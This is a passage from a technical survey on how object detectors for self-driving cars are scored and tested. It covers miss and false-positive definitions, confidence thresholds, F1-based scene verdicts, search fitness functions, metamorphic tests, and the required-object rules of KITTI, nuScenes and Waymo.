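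These definitions affect how many failures of each type a search reports. For detection in images, the guided search in *MultiTest* found an average of 80 misses per detector, but no more than four false detections for any detector. In three-dimensional detection, it found an average of 50 false detections. *MultiTest* suggests that boxes touching no real car are rare in images because the images are relatively small. A wrong box in a busy street scene nearly always touches some car's box and so counts as a location error.

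Its definition of a miss has a worse problem with partly hidden cars. Suppose car B stands partly behind car A, and the detector finds A perfectly but returns nothing for B. The box on A overlaps B's ground-truth box in the image, so B doesn't count as missed under the published formula. The box on A is correct, so it isn't a location error either, and the scene has no errors if the formulas are taken literally.

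Broad categories can also hide differences between failures. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) tested eight detection services by inserting objects into photographs, and distinguished recognition, classification and localisation failures. A manual check of the results found only recognition failures. But that category includes both overlooked objects and boxes on empty regions, so an engineer can't tell from the result which of the two to fix.

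### Duplicates, merged boxes and wrong classes

The number of duplicates depends heavily on non-maximum suppression, the filter that removes overlapping boxes. Among the detectors that Bolya and colleagues compared, FCOS lost the most AP to duplicates, which they attribute to its overlap limit of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5. A tester who finds many duplicates should check this setting before attributing them to the network.

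A merged box is a single box around two or more cars. Bolya and colleagues describe this as a common mistake and saw it in three quite different detectors. They suspect training data is part of the cause, because human annotators sometimes draw one box around a group without marking it as a group. None of the four schemes has a category for merged boxes, and the resulting error counts depend on how far apart the cars are.

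Suppose two cars are equally high and each 100 pixels wide, and the detector returns one box that exactly encloses both. With a gap of 20 pixels between the cars, the box is 220 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.45 with each. At a threshold of 0.5, this gives one false positive and two misses. If the cars instead overlap by 40 pixels, the box is 160 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.63 with each. It then matches one car, leaving one miss and no false positive. A detector that put a perfect box on the front car and overlooked the other would get the same result.

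A tester can look for merged boxes by checking whether one box covers most of two cars. This works best with boxes seen from above, because in a camera image a correct box on the front car may also cover most of the car behind it.

Wrong classes cause a similar ambiguity. If the detector puts an accurate box on a car but labels it "truck", a program that scores each class separately records a missed car and a false truck. A program that discards everything except "car" boxes before matching records only the miss, and one that ignores classes records a correct detection. Some boxes fit two error types. For example, a box labelled "car" may be misplaced on a car but fit a neighbouring truck well. Bolya and colleagues count such boxes as localisation errors and admit that this choice, which affected about 0.8% of Mask R-CNN's boxes, is largely arbitrary.

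### Misses just below the confidence threshold

The final list of boxes does not distinguish a car for which the detector produced no box from a car whose box scored 0.48 when the confidence threshold θ was 0.50. Suppose a set of images contains five cars and the detector produces eight boxes before thresholding. Five are correct, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.48 and 0.20. Three are wrong, with scores of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.35.

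| θ | Matches | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 63% | 100% |

If the program matches boxes in order of confidence, lowering the confidence threshold θ can only reduce misses and increase false positives. Precision may rise or fall.

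A tester who counts only misses will rate almost any detector highly if the threshold is very low. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) used a threshold of 0.05 on orchard images. The detector RT-DETR-L found 97.0% of the apples but also produced 5,061 false positives, so its precision was only 22.5%. YOLO11n found practically the same number of apples with 920 false positives.

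Miller and colleagues examined the candidate boxes inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find how often a missed object had a good box that scored too low, using a score threshold of 0.3. For 58% of the objects that Faster R-CNN missed and 78% of those that RetinaNet missed, at least one candidate had an IoU of 0.5 or more, but no such candidate scored 0.3 or more for any class. In about 7% of cases, a correct box had a high enough score, but the suppression step deleted it in favour of a worse box.

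These percentages don't mean that the detectors nearly found the objects. RetinaNet starts with 163,206 candidates for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, so some candidate will fit almost any object by chance, and its score might be 0.29 or 0.001. A test should therefore record the highest score s among the boxes that fit the car, before the confidence threshold removes any. This also gives an active sampler a robustness value:

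$$\rho = s-\theta$$

With θ = 0.50, a box that scores 0.48 gives −0.02 and a box that scores 0.05 gives −0.45. Both cars are missed, but the second is a much clearer failure.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Sbeyti and Klein (2026), in *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, derive the rule for keeping a box. If p is the probability that the box is correct, C_FP the cost of accepting a wrong box and C_FN the cost of rejecting a correct one, the detector should keep the box when

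$$\frac{p}{1-p}\geq\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

If rejecting a correct box is nine times as bad as accepting a wrong one, the detector should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being correct. The score that corresponds to 10% may vary with distance. A car that covers 200 by 150 pixels at 10 m covers about 25 by 18 at 80 m, and distant objects tend to get lower scores even when their boxes are correct. A single score threshold then removes many correct boxes on distant cars. When Sbeyti and Klein let the threshold vary with distance, they recovered up to 95 correct boxes for every additional false one. A single threshold may be why the detector in Section 1 returned no box for car C, which was 90 m away.

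For a scenario-based test, the sensible threshold is the one the vehicle will use on the road, but a threshold that works well in ordinary conditions may not work in others. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that tuned thresholds on images similar to the training data and then kept them for different conditions. It notes that neither study can guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. In one of them, the detector's main error on unfamiliar driving images was missing objects.

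### How the error type changed the SqueezeDet results

The 2019 experiments with Scenic and SqueezeDet, on images from Grand Theft Auto V, show that a detector's score depends on which errors the test counts. Fremont and colleagues calculated precision and recall for each image and then averaged over images, so an image with one car affects the average as much as an image with ten. If a detector finds the only car in one image and four of ten cars in another, its average recall is 70%, although it found 5 of 11 cars, or 45%.

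The clearest case started from the image, mentioned in Section 1, in which the network returned three boxes for one car. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine scenarios that each kept some features of this scene and varied others. These are five of them:

| What varied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% | 100% |
| Background | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% | 100% |
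| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% | 98.6% |
| Position, but close to the camera and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% | 100% |

Across all nine scenarios, precision ranged from 50.5% to 80.3%, but recall never fell below 98.6%. If each scenario had 150 images with one car each, the recall figures correspond to four missed cars in 1,350 images, so a search for misses would have found almost no failures. But at 50.5% precision, at least about half of the images in that scenario contained a wrong box, and at 80.3%, at least a fifth did.

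Fremont and colleagues concluded from the differences in precision that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure. They then replaced 10% of the training images with scenes of close cars. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, but recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%, so the retrained network would look slightly worse if only misses were counted.

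The weather results in Section 1 follow the same pattern, with a large drop in precision and almost none in recall. If we treat the averages as coming from one pool of cars, sunny scenes at noon had roughly 6 misses and 16 false positives per 100 cars, while rainy scenes at midnight had roughly 7 misses and 35 false positives.

The balance between misses and false positives can also differ between simulated and real scenes. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) gives average counts per frame for CenterPoint, a lidar detector. In CARLA it had 13.31 matches, 4.48 misses and 1.49 false positives, so its precision was 90% and its recall 75%. On nuScenes recordings it had 6.81 matches, 3.30 misses and 2.65 false positives, so its precision was 72% and its recall 67%. Precision differed much more than recall. The real scenes were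 also more complex, so the simulator may not be the only reason for these differences.

Results were least consistent for cars that partly hide each other. Fremont and colleagues tested two sets of models on such scenes. One set was trained on "Driving in the Matrix", a collection of screenshots taken while the game's own software drove at random, and the other on Scenic scenes with two cars in arbitrary positions. All figures are averages over eight training runs.

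| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Matrix | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| Matrix | Overlapping cars | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| Two-car scenes | Two-car scenes | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Two-car scenes | Overlapping cars | 94.6% | 82.1% |

When cars overlap, the problem with the Matrix models appears to be wrong boxes. The two-car models appear to miss cars instead, and their precision hardly changes.

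The Matrix models' recall is much higher on overlapping cars than on Matrix images. Fremont and colleagues think this is because every overlapping scene has exactly two cars, whereas a Matrix image can have many and is harder in that respect. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of overlap and crowding. In the two-car experiment, both test sets have two cars per image, so the drop of almost 14 points in recall is better evidence about the effect of overlap.

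They interpret the Matrix models' lower precision as a sign of poorly placed boxes. That is plausible, but duplicates and boxes on background would also lower precision, so precision alone can't confirm it. Sorting the false positives by type would have shown whether misplaced boxes were the cause.

The Matrix models had an average precision (AP) of 36.1 on Matrix images and 61.7 on overlapping cars, so by this measure the overlapping scenes were the easier test. AP depends on recall as well as precision, and the many missed cars in the Matrix images lowered it.

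## From errors on single cars to a failing scene

A search for counterexamples needs one verdict per scene, so the tester has to decide which errors, and how many, make a scene fail. Studies use four kinds of rule:

- Any error fails the scene. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, use this rule for detectors that find screws.
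- Any missed car fails the scene, whatever else the detector returns.
- The scene fails if a score calculated from its matches and errors is too low.
- The scene fails if the detector's output changes after a change to the scene that shouldn't matter.

The rules give different results for the scene at the end of Section 1. Suppose the tester accepts the box on car B and doesn't require the detector to find the distant car C. The detector has then found both required cars and returned one extra box. The scene fails if any error counts and passes if only misses count. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is exactly 0.8, which is the limit in the best-documented example of a score rule.

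### Requiring an F1 score above 0.8

Kim and colleagues match boxes to cars at an IoU above 0.5, count duplicates as false positives, and call an image correct if its F1 score is greater than 0.8. In terms of matches (TP), false positives (FP) and misses (FN), the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Setting this greater than 0.8 and rearranging gives a much simpler rule:

$$TP>2\,(FP+FN)$$

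An image is correct if it has more than two matches for every error. For a scene with n cars and a single mistake, the scores are

$$\text{one miss: }\frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1}\qquad\text{one extra box: }\frac{2n}{2n+1}\qquad\text{one misplaced box: }\frac{n-1}{n}$$

A misplaced box costs the most because it counts as both a false positive and a miss.

| Cars in the scene | One miss | One extra box | One misplaced box |
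|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, fail | 0.67, fail | 0.00, fail |
| 2 | 0.67, fail | 0.80, fail | 0.50, fail |
| 3 | 0.80, fail | 0.86, pass | 0.67, fail |
| 4 | 0.86, pass | 0.89, pass | 0.75, fail |
| 5 | 0.89, pass | 0.91, pass | 0.80, fail |
| 6 | 0.91, pass | 0.92, pass | 0.83, pass |

One missed car fails a scene of three cars but not a scene of four. One extra box fails only scenes with fewer than three cars, and one misplaced box fails only scenes with fewer than six.

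Three of the scores are exactly 0.8, so these scenes would pass if the rule were "at least 0.8". Rounding can also change the result. With five cars and one misplaced box, precision and recall are both 0.8. A program that calculates F1 from them in ordinary floating-point arithmetic gets 0.8000000000000002 and passes the scene, while one that calculates F1 directly from the counts gets 0.8 and fails it.

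The number of cars has a large effect on how many scenes fail. Suppose a detector finds each car with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, and never returns a wrong box. It is equally good in every scene, but the share of scenes that pass changes as follows:

| Cars in the scene | Pass if no car is missed | Pass if F1 is above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 73% | 73% |
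| 4 | 66% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% |
| 6 | 53% | 89% |

If the scenario produces one to six cars equally often, scenes with one to three cars make up 31% of the failures under the any-miss rule and 69% under the F1 rule. An engineer looking at the F1 counterexamples might conclude that the detector has trouble with nearly empty roads. The any-miss rule is biased the other way, so its counterexamples would suggest trouble with crowded roads.

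The F1 score also doesn't depend on which car the detector missed. In one scenario that Kim and colleagues tested, the nearest car suddenly moves into the ego vehicle's lane while an oncoming car drifts over the centre line. They note that failing to detect these two of the four cars could be dangerous. But if the detector misses only the car cutting in, the F1 score is 0.86 and the image counts as correct. If it detects all four cars but adds two harmless extra boxes, the score is 0.80 and the image counts as incorrect.

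F1 is undefined when the road is empty and the detector correctly returns no boxes, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0. A test for false boxes on an empty road therefore needs a separate rule.

### Failure rules learned from F1 labels

Kim and colleagues used their pass-or-fail labels to describe the conditions under which SqueezeDet works or fails. They trained it on 10,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V with one to four cars each, then wrote four Scenic scenarios. For each scenario, they generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them.

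The researchers learned the rules with two methods. A decision tree splits the whole set of images by one feature after another, for example by distance and then by car model. The "anchors" method starts from a single image and looks for a short condition under which similar images nearly always get the same label. They ran both methods with and without information about the network's internal activity, and kept the most precise rule. To test the rules describing failure, they added each one to its scenario program and generated 500 new images.

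| Scenario | What an image needs to pass | Correct images | Incorrect images, original program | Incorrect images, with failure rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one car on a traffic island | no errors | 65.3% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| 2: two cars, one partly hidden | no errors | 72.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| 3: three cars merging in low sun | all cars found, at most one extra box | 61.7% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
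| 4: four cars, one cutting in | at most one miss or one extra box, not both | 89.6% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The second column, which follows from the F1 rule, shows why the success rates can't be used to rank the scenarios by difficulty. Scenario 4 has by far the highest rate, but it is also the only one in which an image can pass with a missed car. The locations, lighting and car positions also differ, so the rates alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

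The failure rules picked out conditions in which the detector failed on a larger share of images. In scenario 1, the best rule requires the other car to be a park ranger model, within 8.84 m of the camera and in a certain part of the map. The detector did well when the car was more than about 11 m away. Kim and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, since a close car is large and easy to see.

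Extra boxes could explain it. In the related Scenic experiments (Section 3), SqueezeDet found nearly every close car but often put several boxes on it. In a scene with one car, a single duplicate lowers the F1 score to 0.67, so the image fails. If this happened in scenario 1, a test that counted only misses would have passed most of these images and would not have led to the rule about close cars. The labels can't show whether it did, because they record only "correct" or "incorrect".

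Scenario 2 has a clearer example of an extra box deciding the label. The game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera, although the scenario program contained none, and the detector often labelled them as cars. With two real cars, one such box gives an F1 score of exactly 0.8, so the image fails. In scenarios 3 and 4, the same mistake would not have made the image fail. Kim and colleagues suspect that the pedestrians made the anchors method do relatively badly in scenario 2. The program had no feature for pedestrians, so a rule based on its features couldn't include them.

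The extracted rules therefore describe failure at this particular limit. At a limit of 0.9, an image needs more than 4.5 matches per error, so any error would fail an image in all four scenarios. At 0.7, a three-car image with one miss would pass. Scenario 1 is the least sensitive, because its labels stay the same for any limit between 0.67 and 1. The labels in scenario 4 would change the most at 0.9. The present rule for that scenario also rests on few examples, since only about 100 of the 950 images (10.4%) failed. That rule specifies three car models and three ranges of colour. Another method's rule for the same scenario produced failures in 9.9% of new images, a slightly lower rate than the original program's.

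### Separate limits for precision and recall

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, also match boxes at an IoU above 0.5, but they call an image misclassified if its precision or its recall is below 0.75. For small numbers of errors, the two rules compare as follows:

| Mistakes in the scene | Fewest cars for a pass, F1 above 0.8 | Fewest cars for a pass, precision and recall at least 0.75 |
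|---|---|---|
| One miss | 4 | 4 |
| One extra box | 3 | 3 |
| One misplaced box | 6 | 4 |
| Two misses | 7 | 8 |
| Two extra boxes | 5 | 6 |

The F1 rule is stricter on a scene with one miss and one false positive, because F1 adds the two kinds of error together, while separate limits are stricter on a scene with two errors of the same kind.

Dreossi and colleagues pasted one, two or three cars onto photographs of roads, so only the first rows of such a table apply to their images. An image fails if the detector misses a car or misplaces its box. One extra box also fails an image with one or two cars, but not an image with three, because precision is then exactly 0.75, which isn't below the limit.

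The rule affects retraining as well as the failure rate, because the study adds misclassified images to the detector's training set. An image with three correctly detected cars and one box on a bush is never added, so the rule limits what the detector can learn from its extra boxes in the busiest images.

In the later paper on the VerifAI toolkit, Dreossi and colleagues give no numerical rule for images and refer readers to the augmentation study for details. The failed image from Section 1, with two cars and one detection, has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of at most 0.67, so it fails under every rule discussed so far except a comparison between images. Dreossi and colleagues also argue that a formal specification for a perception component is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write, and they mostly test detectors through the behaviour of the whole vehicle. In this view, a limit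 on precision or F1 is a convenient way to sort images but doesn't define what a detector must do.

### Scores that guide the search

As Section 1 explained, a pass or fail verdict alone gives an active sampler little information, so a search usually needs a separate score. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a fitness function, which gives each test one or more numbers, and an oracle, which turns those numbers into a pass or a fail. In the search described in *SimFusion* (2026), scenarios with better fitness values have a higher chance of producing the next set of variations, and at the end the program returns only the scenarios that the oracle marked as failures.

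F1 is only slightly better than the verdict as a fitness function, because it changes in jumps. Suppose the fog gradually thickens in a scene with three cars, two of which the detector finds easily. The third car's box fits well throughout, and the confidence threshold is 0.50.

| Fog | Confidence in the third car | F1 | Verdict | Confidence minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.00 | pass | 0.42 |
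| Light | 0.74 | 1.00 | pass | 0.24 |
| Medium | 0.56 | 1.00 | pass | 0.06 |
| Thick | 0.48 | 0.80 | fail | −0.02 |
| Very thick | 0.12 | 0.80 | fail | −0.38 |

The F1 scores of the first three scenes give a sampler no basis for choosing thicker fog. The robustness value from Section 3, in the last column, points toward thicker fog from the second scene on. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) similarly finds success or failure too sparse a signal for comparing tests of a robot arm, and uses the largest errors in an object's position and rotation.

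Counting errors also gives a score that changes in steps, although averaging can make the steps smaller. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for weaknesses in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, using the average number of obstacles within sensor range that Apollo missed per frame. Each simulation had 50 frames, so an obstacle missed in 12 of them would add 0.24 to the average rather than 0 or 1.

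The search in *MultiTest*, which inserts cars into KITTI recordings, combines steps with a gradual term. If d is an object's distance from the lidar, capped at the sensor's maximum range D, and s is a box's confidence, the score it tries to increase is

$$0.5\sum_{\text{missed}}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)+0.25\sum_{\text{false}}s\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)+0.25\,\max(1-\mathrm{IoU})$$

The last term uses the worst fit among boxes that touch a real car. With a range of 100 m, a missed car at 20 m adds 0.40, a false box at the same distance with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.18, and a box with an IoU of 0.4 adds 0.15. The program keeps an inserted car only if the score rises. Only the last term can rise when a correct detection gets worse, and it measures the position of the box, so a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 has no effect if the box stays in place.

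For three-dimensional detection, the guided search found an average of 108 misses per detector, compared with 72 for random insertion. False detections increased less, from 45 to 50, perhaps partly because the score gives misses twice the weight of false detections. *MultiTest* suggests that developers could change the weights to look for particular types of error.

Isaku and colleagues use fully gradual scores. For every object in an image, their program finds the box of the right class with the highest IoU, then averages the confidences and IoUs of these boxes. The search adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the image and adjusts it to lower both averages while keeping the patch small and faint. For three screw detectors, it produced failures in 10.4% to 26.3% of cases, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% for random patches with the same number of attempts. This is good evidence that guidance helps,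 but the comparison with random search doesn't show how much worse a stepwise score would have been.

Averages have a drawback when the verdict depends on the worst car. Suppose a test fails any scene with a missed car, the IoU threshold is 0.5, and the search has found these two scenes:

| IoU for each of four cars | Average | Lowest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | pass |
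| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | fail |

A sampler designed to lower the average will favor the first scene, even though it has no errors. Many of the scenes it samples may contain only mediocre boxes, none of them wrong.

The way robustness values combine, described in Section 1, suggests a better score. Every car must be found, so the scene's value is the minimum over the cars. One good box is enough for each car, so the car's value is the maximum over the boxes. A box has to meet both the IoU threshold a and the confidence threshold θ. For car i and box j, this gives

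$$\rho=\min_i\;\max_j\;\min\left(\mathrm{IoU}_{ij}-a,\;s_j-\theta\right)$$

Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 and a car has two candidate boxes, one with an IoU of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.45, and the other with an IoU of 0.55 and a confidence of 0.90. Their values are −0.05 and 0.05, so the car is found by a margin of 0.05. To count extra boxes as failures too, the tester can subtract the highest confidence among unmatched boxes from the confidence threshold θ and use the lower of the two values. The formula leaves out duplicate suppression and one-to-one matching, and it treats a shortfall of 0.05 in IoU as equal to one of 0.05 in confidence for convenience only.

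Gradual scores can also lead a search to scenes that barely fail. A search that stops as soon as a scene fails typically returns a box with an IoU of 0.49 or a confidence of 0.48. Isaku and colleagues look for such cases on purpose, because small changes in lighting are more likely in practice than drastic ones. This is a reasonable way to find out how close a detector is to failing. But lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 may remove almost all of these failures, so a list of them should include how far each score falls below the threshold.

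A search can also lower a score by producing useless images. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) uses the IoU for cars as its fitness value and minimizes it. It gives irrelevant images, such as those without cars, a value of 2. This is worse than any real IoU, which cannot exceed 1, so the search discards those images.

### Comparing two related images

Metamorphic testing compares a detector's outputs on two related images. The tester states how the outputs should be related, for example that adding a car to one side of a picture shouldn't make the detector stop detecting the cars already in it. This requires no ground-truth boxes for the original image, so it works on unannotated photographs.

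MetaOD, the tool in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, runs a detector on a photograph and treats its boxes as correct. It pastes in an object from another photograph, without covering anything the detector had found, and runs the detector again. It then removes the box on the new object and compares the rest with the original boxes. The image fails if the mean average precision, which is average precision (AP) averaged over the classes, is below 100%.

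Across eight detectors, 38,345 of 292,206 images failed, or 13.1%. This rate overstates how often inserting an object causes a failure, because after a failure MetaOD moved the inserted object towards the middle of the other objects and counted the new image only if it also failed. Without these 9,386 extra images, 28,959 of 282,820 failed, or 10.2%. Position also affected the failure rate in a smaller trial, where 17% of images failed when the object was placed near an existing one, compared with 10% when it was placed at random.

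An image can meet the 100% AP requirement even if the new output has an extra box, as long as that box has a lower confidence than every correct one. Suppose the original output has three cars, and the new output has the same three with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, plus a box on empty road. If the extra box has a confidence of 0.6, it ranks below all three cars and AP stays at 100%. If it has a confidence of 0.85, it ranks second, AP drops to about 83%, and the image fails.

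MetaOD also ignores whether the detector finds the inserted object, since a badly blended object might be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to real roads. *MultiTest* renders its cars with simulated sensors and requires the detector to find them. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests detectors that combine lidar scans from several vehicles, does the same. It also adds a test that deletes a car and fills in the road and any cars that were hidden behind it. The detector should still find every other object it found before and return no box for the deleted car.

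### False alarms in metamorphic tests

If the outputs differ, at least one of them should be wrong. Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, rely on this reasoning for software that locates people's joints in images. But two detector outputs can both be correct and still differ, because the matching rule accepts a range of boxes. *GenMorph* (2023), a tool that generates metamorphic relations for ordinary software, defines a false positive in this way: both outputs are correct, but the test reports a violation. (This is a false alarm in the test, unlike a false positive of the detector.)

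A detector can find the car in both images and still fail a comparison of its two outputs. Suppose its box is too far left by 20% of the car's width in the first image and too far right by the same amount in the second. Each box has an IoU of 0.67 with the real car, so both match at a threshold of 0.5. The two boxes have an IoU of only 0.43 with each other, so comparing them at the same threshold counts one lost car and one new false detection.

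This is why the three insertion studies compare outputs through AP, which tolerates some movement, rather than requiring identical boxes. The amount of tolerance can decide the result. Isaku and colleagues examined 97,520 altered images in which one of their detectors still got everything right. They counted a violation if the IoU with the correct box had changed by more than 0.05, which happened in 10.5% of the images. A tolerance of 0.10 would have reduced that rate to 0.1%. For changes in confidence, the same increase in tolerance lowers the rate from 17.8% to 7.3%. Duran and colleagues let the user set the tolerance. On one dataset, they found that their method with suitable settings gave results on a par with tests against human annotations.

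An inserted car can also cause a false alarm by hiding another car. MetaOD avoids overlaps, while *MultiTest* doesn't require the detector to find a car if the inserted objects hide more than 90% of it.

Someone has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), interpreting violations was still entirely manual. The MetaOD study checked about 800 of its more than 28,000 failing images by hand.

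A simulator makes this much easier, because the tester can compare both outputs with the correct boxes. If both are correct, the violation is a false alarm. The correct boxes also reveal errors that a metamorphic test can't find, such as a distant car that the detector misses in both images.

Comparing related scenes helps find causes even when the correct boxes are available. If the detector finds a car, then misses it after the simulator adds a van in the next lane, the van probably contributed to the miss. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply this idea to a whole vehicle. They run Apollo with and without a simulated sensor fault, such as raindrops on the camera lens, and look for safety violations that the fault caused. They reproduced more than 60% of these violations with a real vehicle.

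## Which cars the detector is required to find

In the scene at the end of Section 1, the detector returned no box for car C, which was 90 m away and only a few pixels wide. This is a miss only if the test required the detector to find C. Testers usually decide by one or more of these properties:

- Occlusion is how much of the car other objects hide.
- Truncation is how much of the car lies outside the edge of the image.
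- A minimum box height excuses the detector from finding cars that appear shorter than a given number of pixels.
- A distance cutoff excuses it from finding cars beyond a given number of metres.
- A minimum number of lidar points excuses it from finding cars that the laser scanner barely touched.

### Required, ignored or absent

A tester who doesn't want to require the detector to find car C can delete the car from the ground truth or mark it as ignored. An ignored object is a real object that the detector can find or miss without penalty.

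| Status of car C | Detector returns a good box on C | Detector returns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Required | match | miss |
| Ignored | no effect | no effect |
| Deleted | false positive | no effect |

Deleting distant cars therefore penalises detectors that can see far, as the 50 m cutoff in the CARLA sample code does (Section 1).

KITTI had a version of this problem until April 2017. According to cvlibs, the scoring program left out ground-truth boxes below the minimum height but kept predictions below it. At the easy level, where the minimum is 40 pixels, a correct box on a car 30 pixels tall counted as a false positive. The program now filters predictions by height too.

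Deleting small predictions before matching can turn a correct detection into a miss. Suppose a car is 41 pixels tall and its predicted box is 39 pixels tall, with an IoU of 0.95. If the program deletes the predicted box for being too small, it records the car as missed. It's safer to match the boxes first and then discard small predictions that matched nothing.

Some tests ignore whole areas. In July 2012, cvlibs added "don't care" labels to KITTI for regions with unlabelled objects, and a box in such a region doesn't count as a false positive. nuScenes ignores bicycle racks because, as Caesar and colleagues explain, the annotators didn't label the bicycles in them individually. But ignoring a region also excuses a box on empty pavement inside it. A simulator has a complete list of objects, so the tester can ignore single cars and still count boxes on empty ground as false positives.

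Ignoring a car can also cause the program to miss duplicate detections. If the tester ignores the half-hidden car B, a second box on car A may overlap B's box enough that the program doesn't count it as an error. Before leaving an unmatched box uncounted, the program should check whether the box fits a required car better than the ignored one.

### The rules of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo

KITTI has three levels of difficulty, which cvlibs defines as follows:

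| Level | Minimum box height | Occlusion | Maximum truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | at most partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | at most difficult to see | 50% |

Every car that meets the easy limits also meets the moderate and hard limits, so the hard level covers all the required cars. The official ranking uses the moderate level.

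Annotators judged the occlusion levels by eye. TensorFlow's description of the dataset lists four codes, none with a percentage: fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown. A simulator can compute that car A hides 50% of car B, but the tester still has to decide whether B is "partly" or "largely" occluded. That choice determines whether the detector must find B at the moderate level.

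nuScenes uses sensor points and distance. Caesar and colleagues annotated an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, explain that a box without any points probably belongs to a hidden or distant object. They also describe a bias in this rule: lidar or radar sometimes picks up an object that the cameras can't see, and a camera-only detector then loses points for missing it.

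The nuScenes score covers only objects within 50 m, as Hays, Ramanan and Kong (2022) point out, although the dataset has labels for cars up to 200 m away. The detector therefore has to find a car at 49 m with a single lidar point, but not labelled objects at 80 m, some of which have as many as 100 points.

The Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, divides objects by the number of lidar points. Under the rules in Waymo's *3D Detection*, objects with more than five points belong to LEVEL_1. LEVEL_2 contains objects with one to five points and any others that the dataset marks as LEVEL_2. The LEVEL_2 score covers both groups, and objects without any points don't count. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) adds a distance limit, since the lidar labels only go out to 75 m. The dataset's separate camera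 labels include every vehicle visible in the images, whatever the lidar recorded.

These rules can give different verdicts on the same output. Suppose a scene contains five cars, none of them truncated, and the detector finds cars 1 and 2:

| Car | Distance | Height in image | Hidden | Lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 54 pixels | no | 400 |
| 2 | 35 m | 31 pixels | about a third | 60 |
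| 3 | 40 m | 27 pixels | most of it | 4 |
| 4 | 60 m | 18 pixels | no | 20 |
| 5 | 100 m | 11 pixels | no | 3 |

| Rule | Required cars | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI easy | 1 | none | 100% |
| KITTI moderate | 1, 2 | none | 100% |
| KITTI hard | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 67% |
| nuScenes | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 67% |
| Waymo LEVEL_1 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 67% |
| Waymo LEVEL_2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 50% |

If a single miss fails the scene, the scene passes at KITTI's easy and moderate levels and fails under the other four rules. The reason for the failure also depends on the rule, so an engineer using the nuScenes rule would look into hidden cars, while one using LEVEL_1 would look into distant ones. None of the rules requires the detector to find car 5.

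The effect can be much larger on real data. PointPillars, an older lidar detector, had an average precision of only 1% for bicycles on nuScenes. When Caesar and colleagues counted only boxes on roads and pavements, the same detector scored 30%. They think bicycles elsewhere are mostly parked and partly hidden. A vehicle rarely needs to react to those, so the 30% is probably more relevant to driving.

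### What the limits mean on the road

A height limit in pixels is also a distance limit. If f is the camera's focal length in pixels, a car of height H at distance Z appears

$$h=\frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels tall. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 721 pixels, so a car 1.5 m tall shrinks to 40 pixels at 27 m and to 25 pixels at 43 m. A lorry 4 m tall is still 25 pixels tall at 115 m. The rule therefore requires the detector to find lorries much further away than cars.

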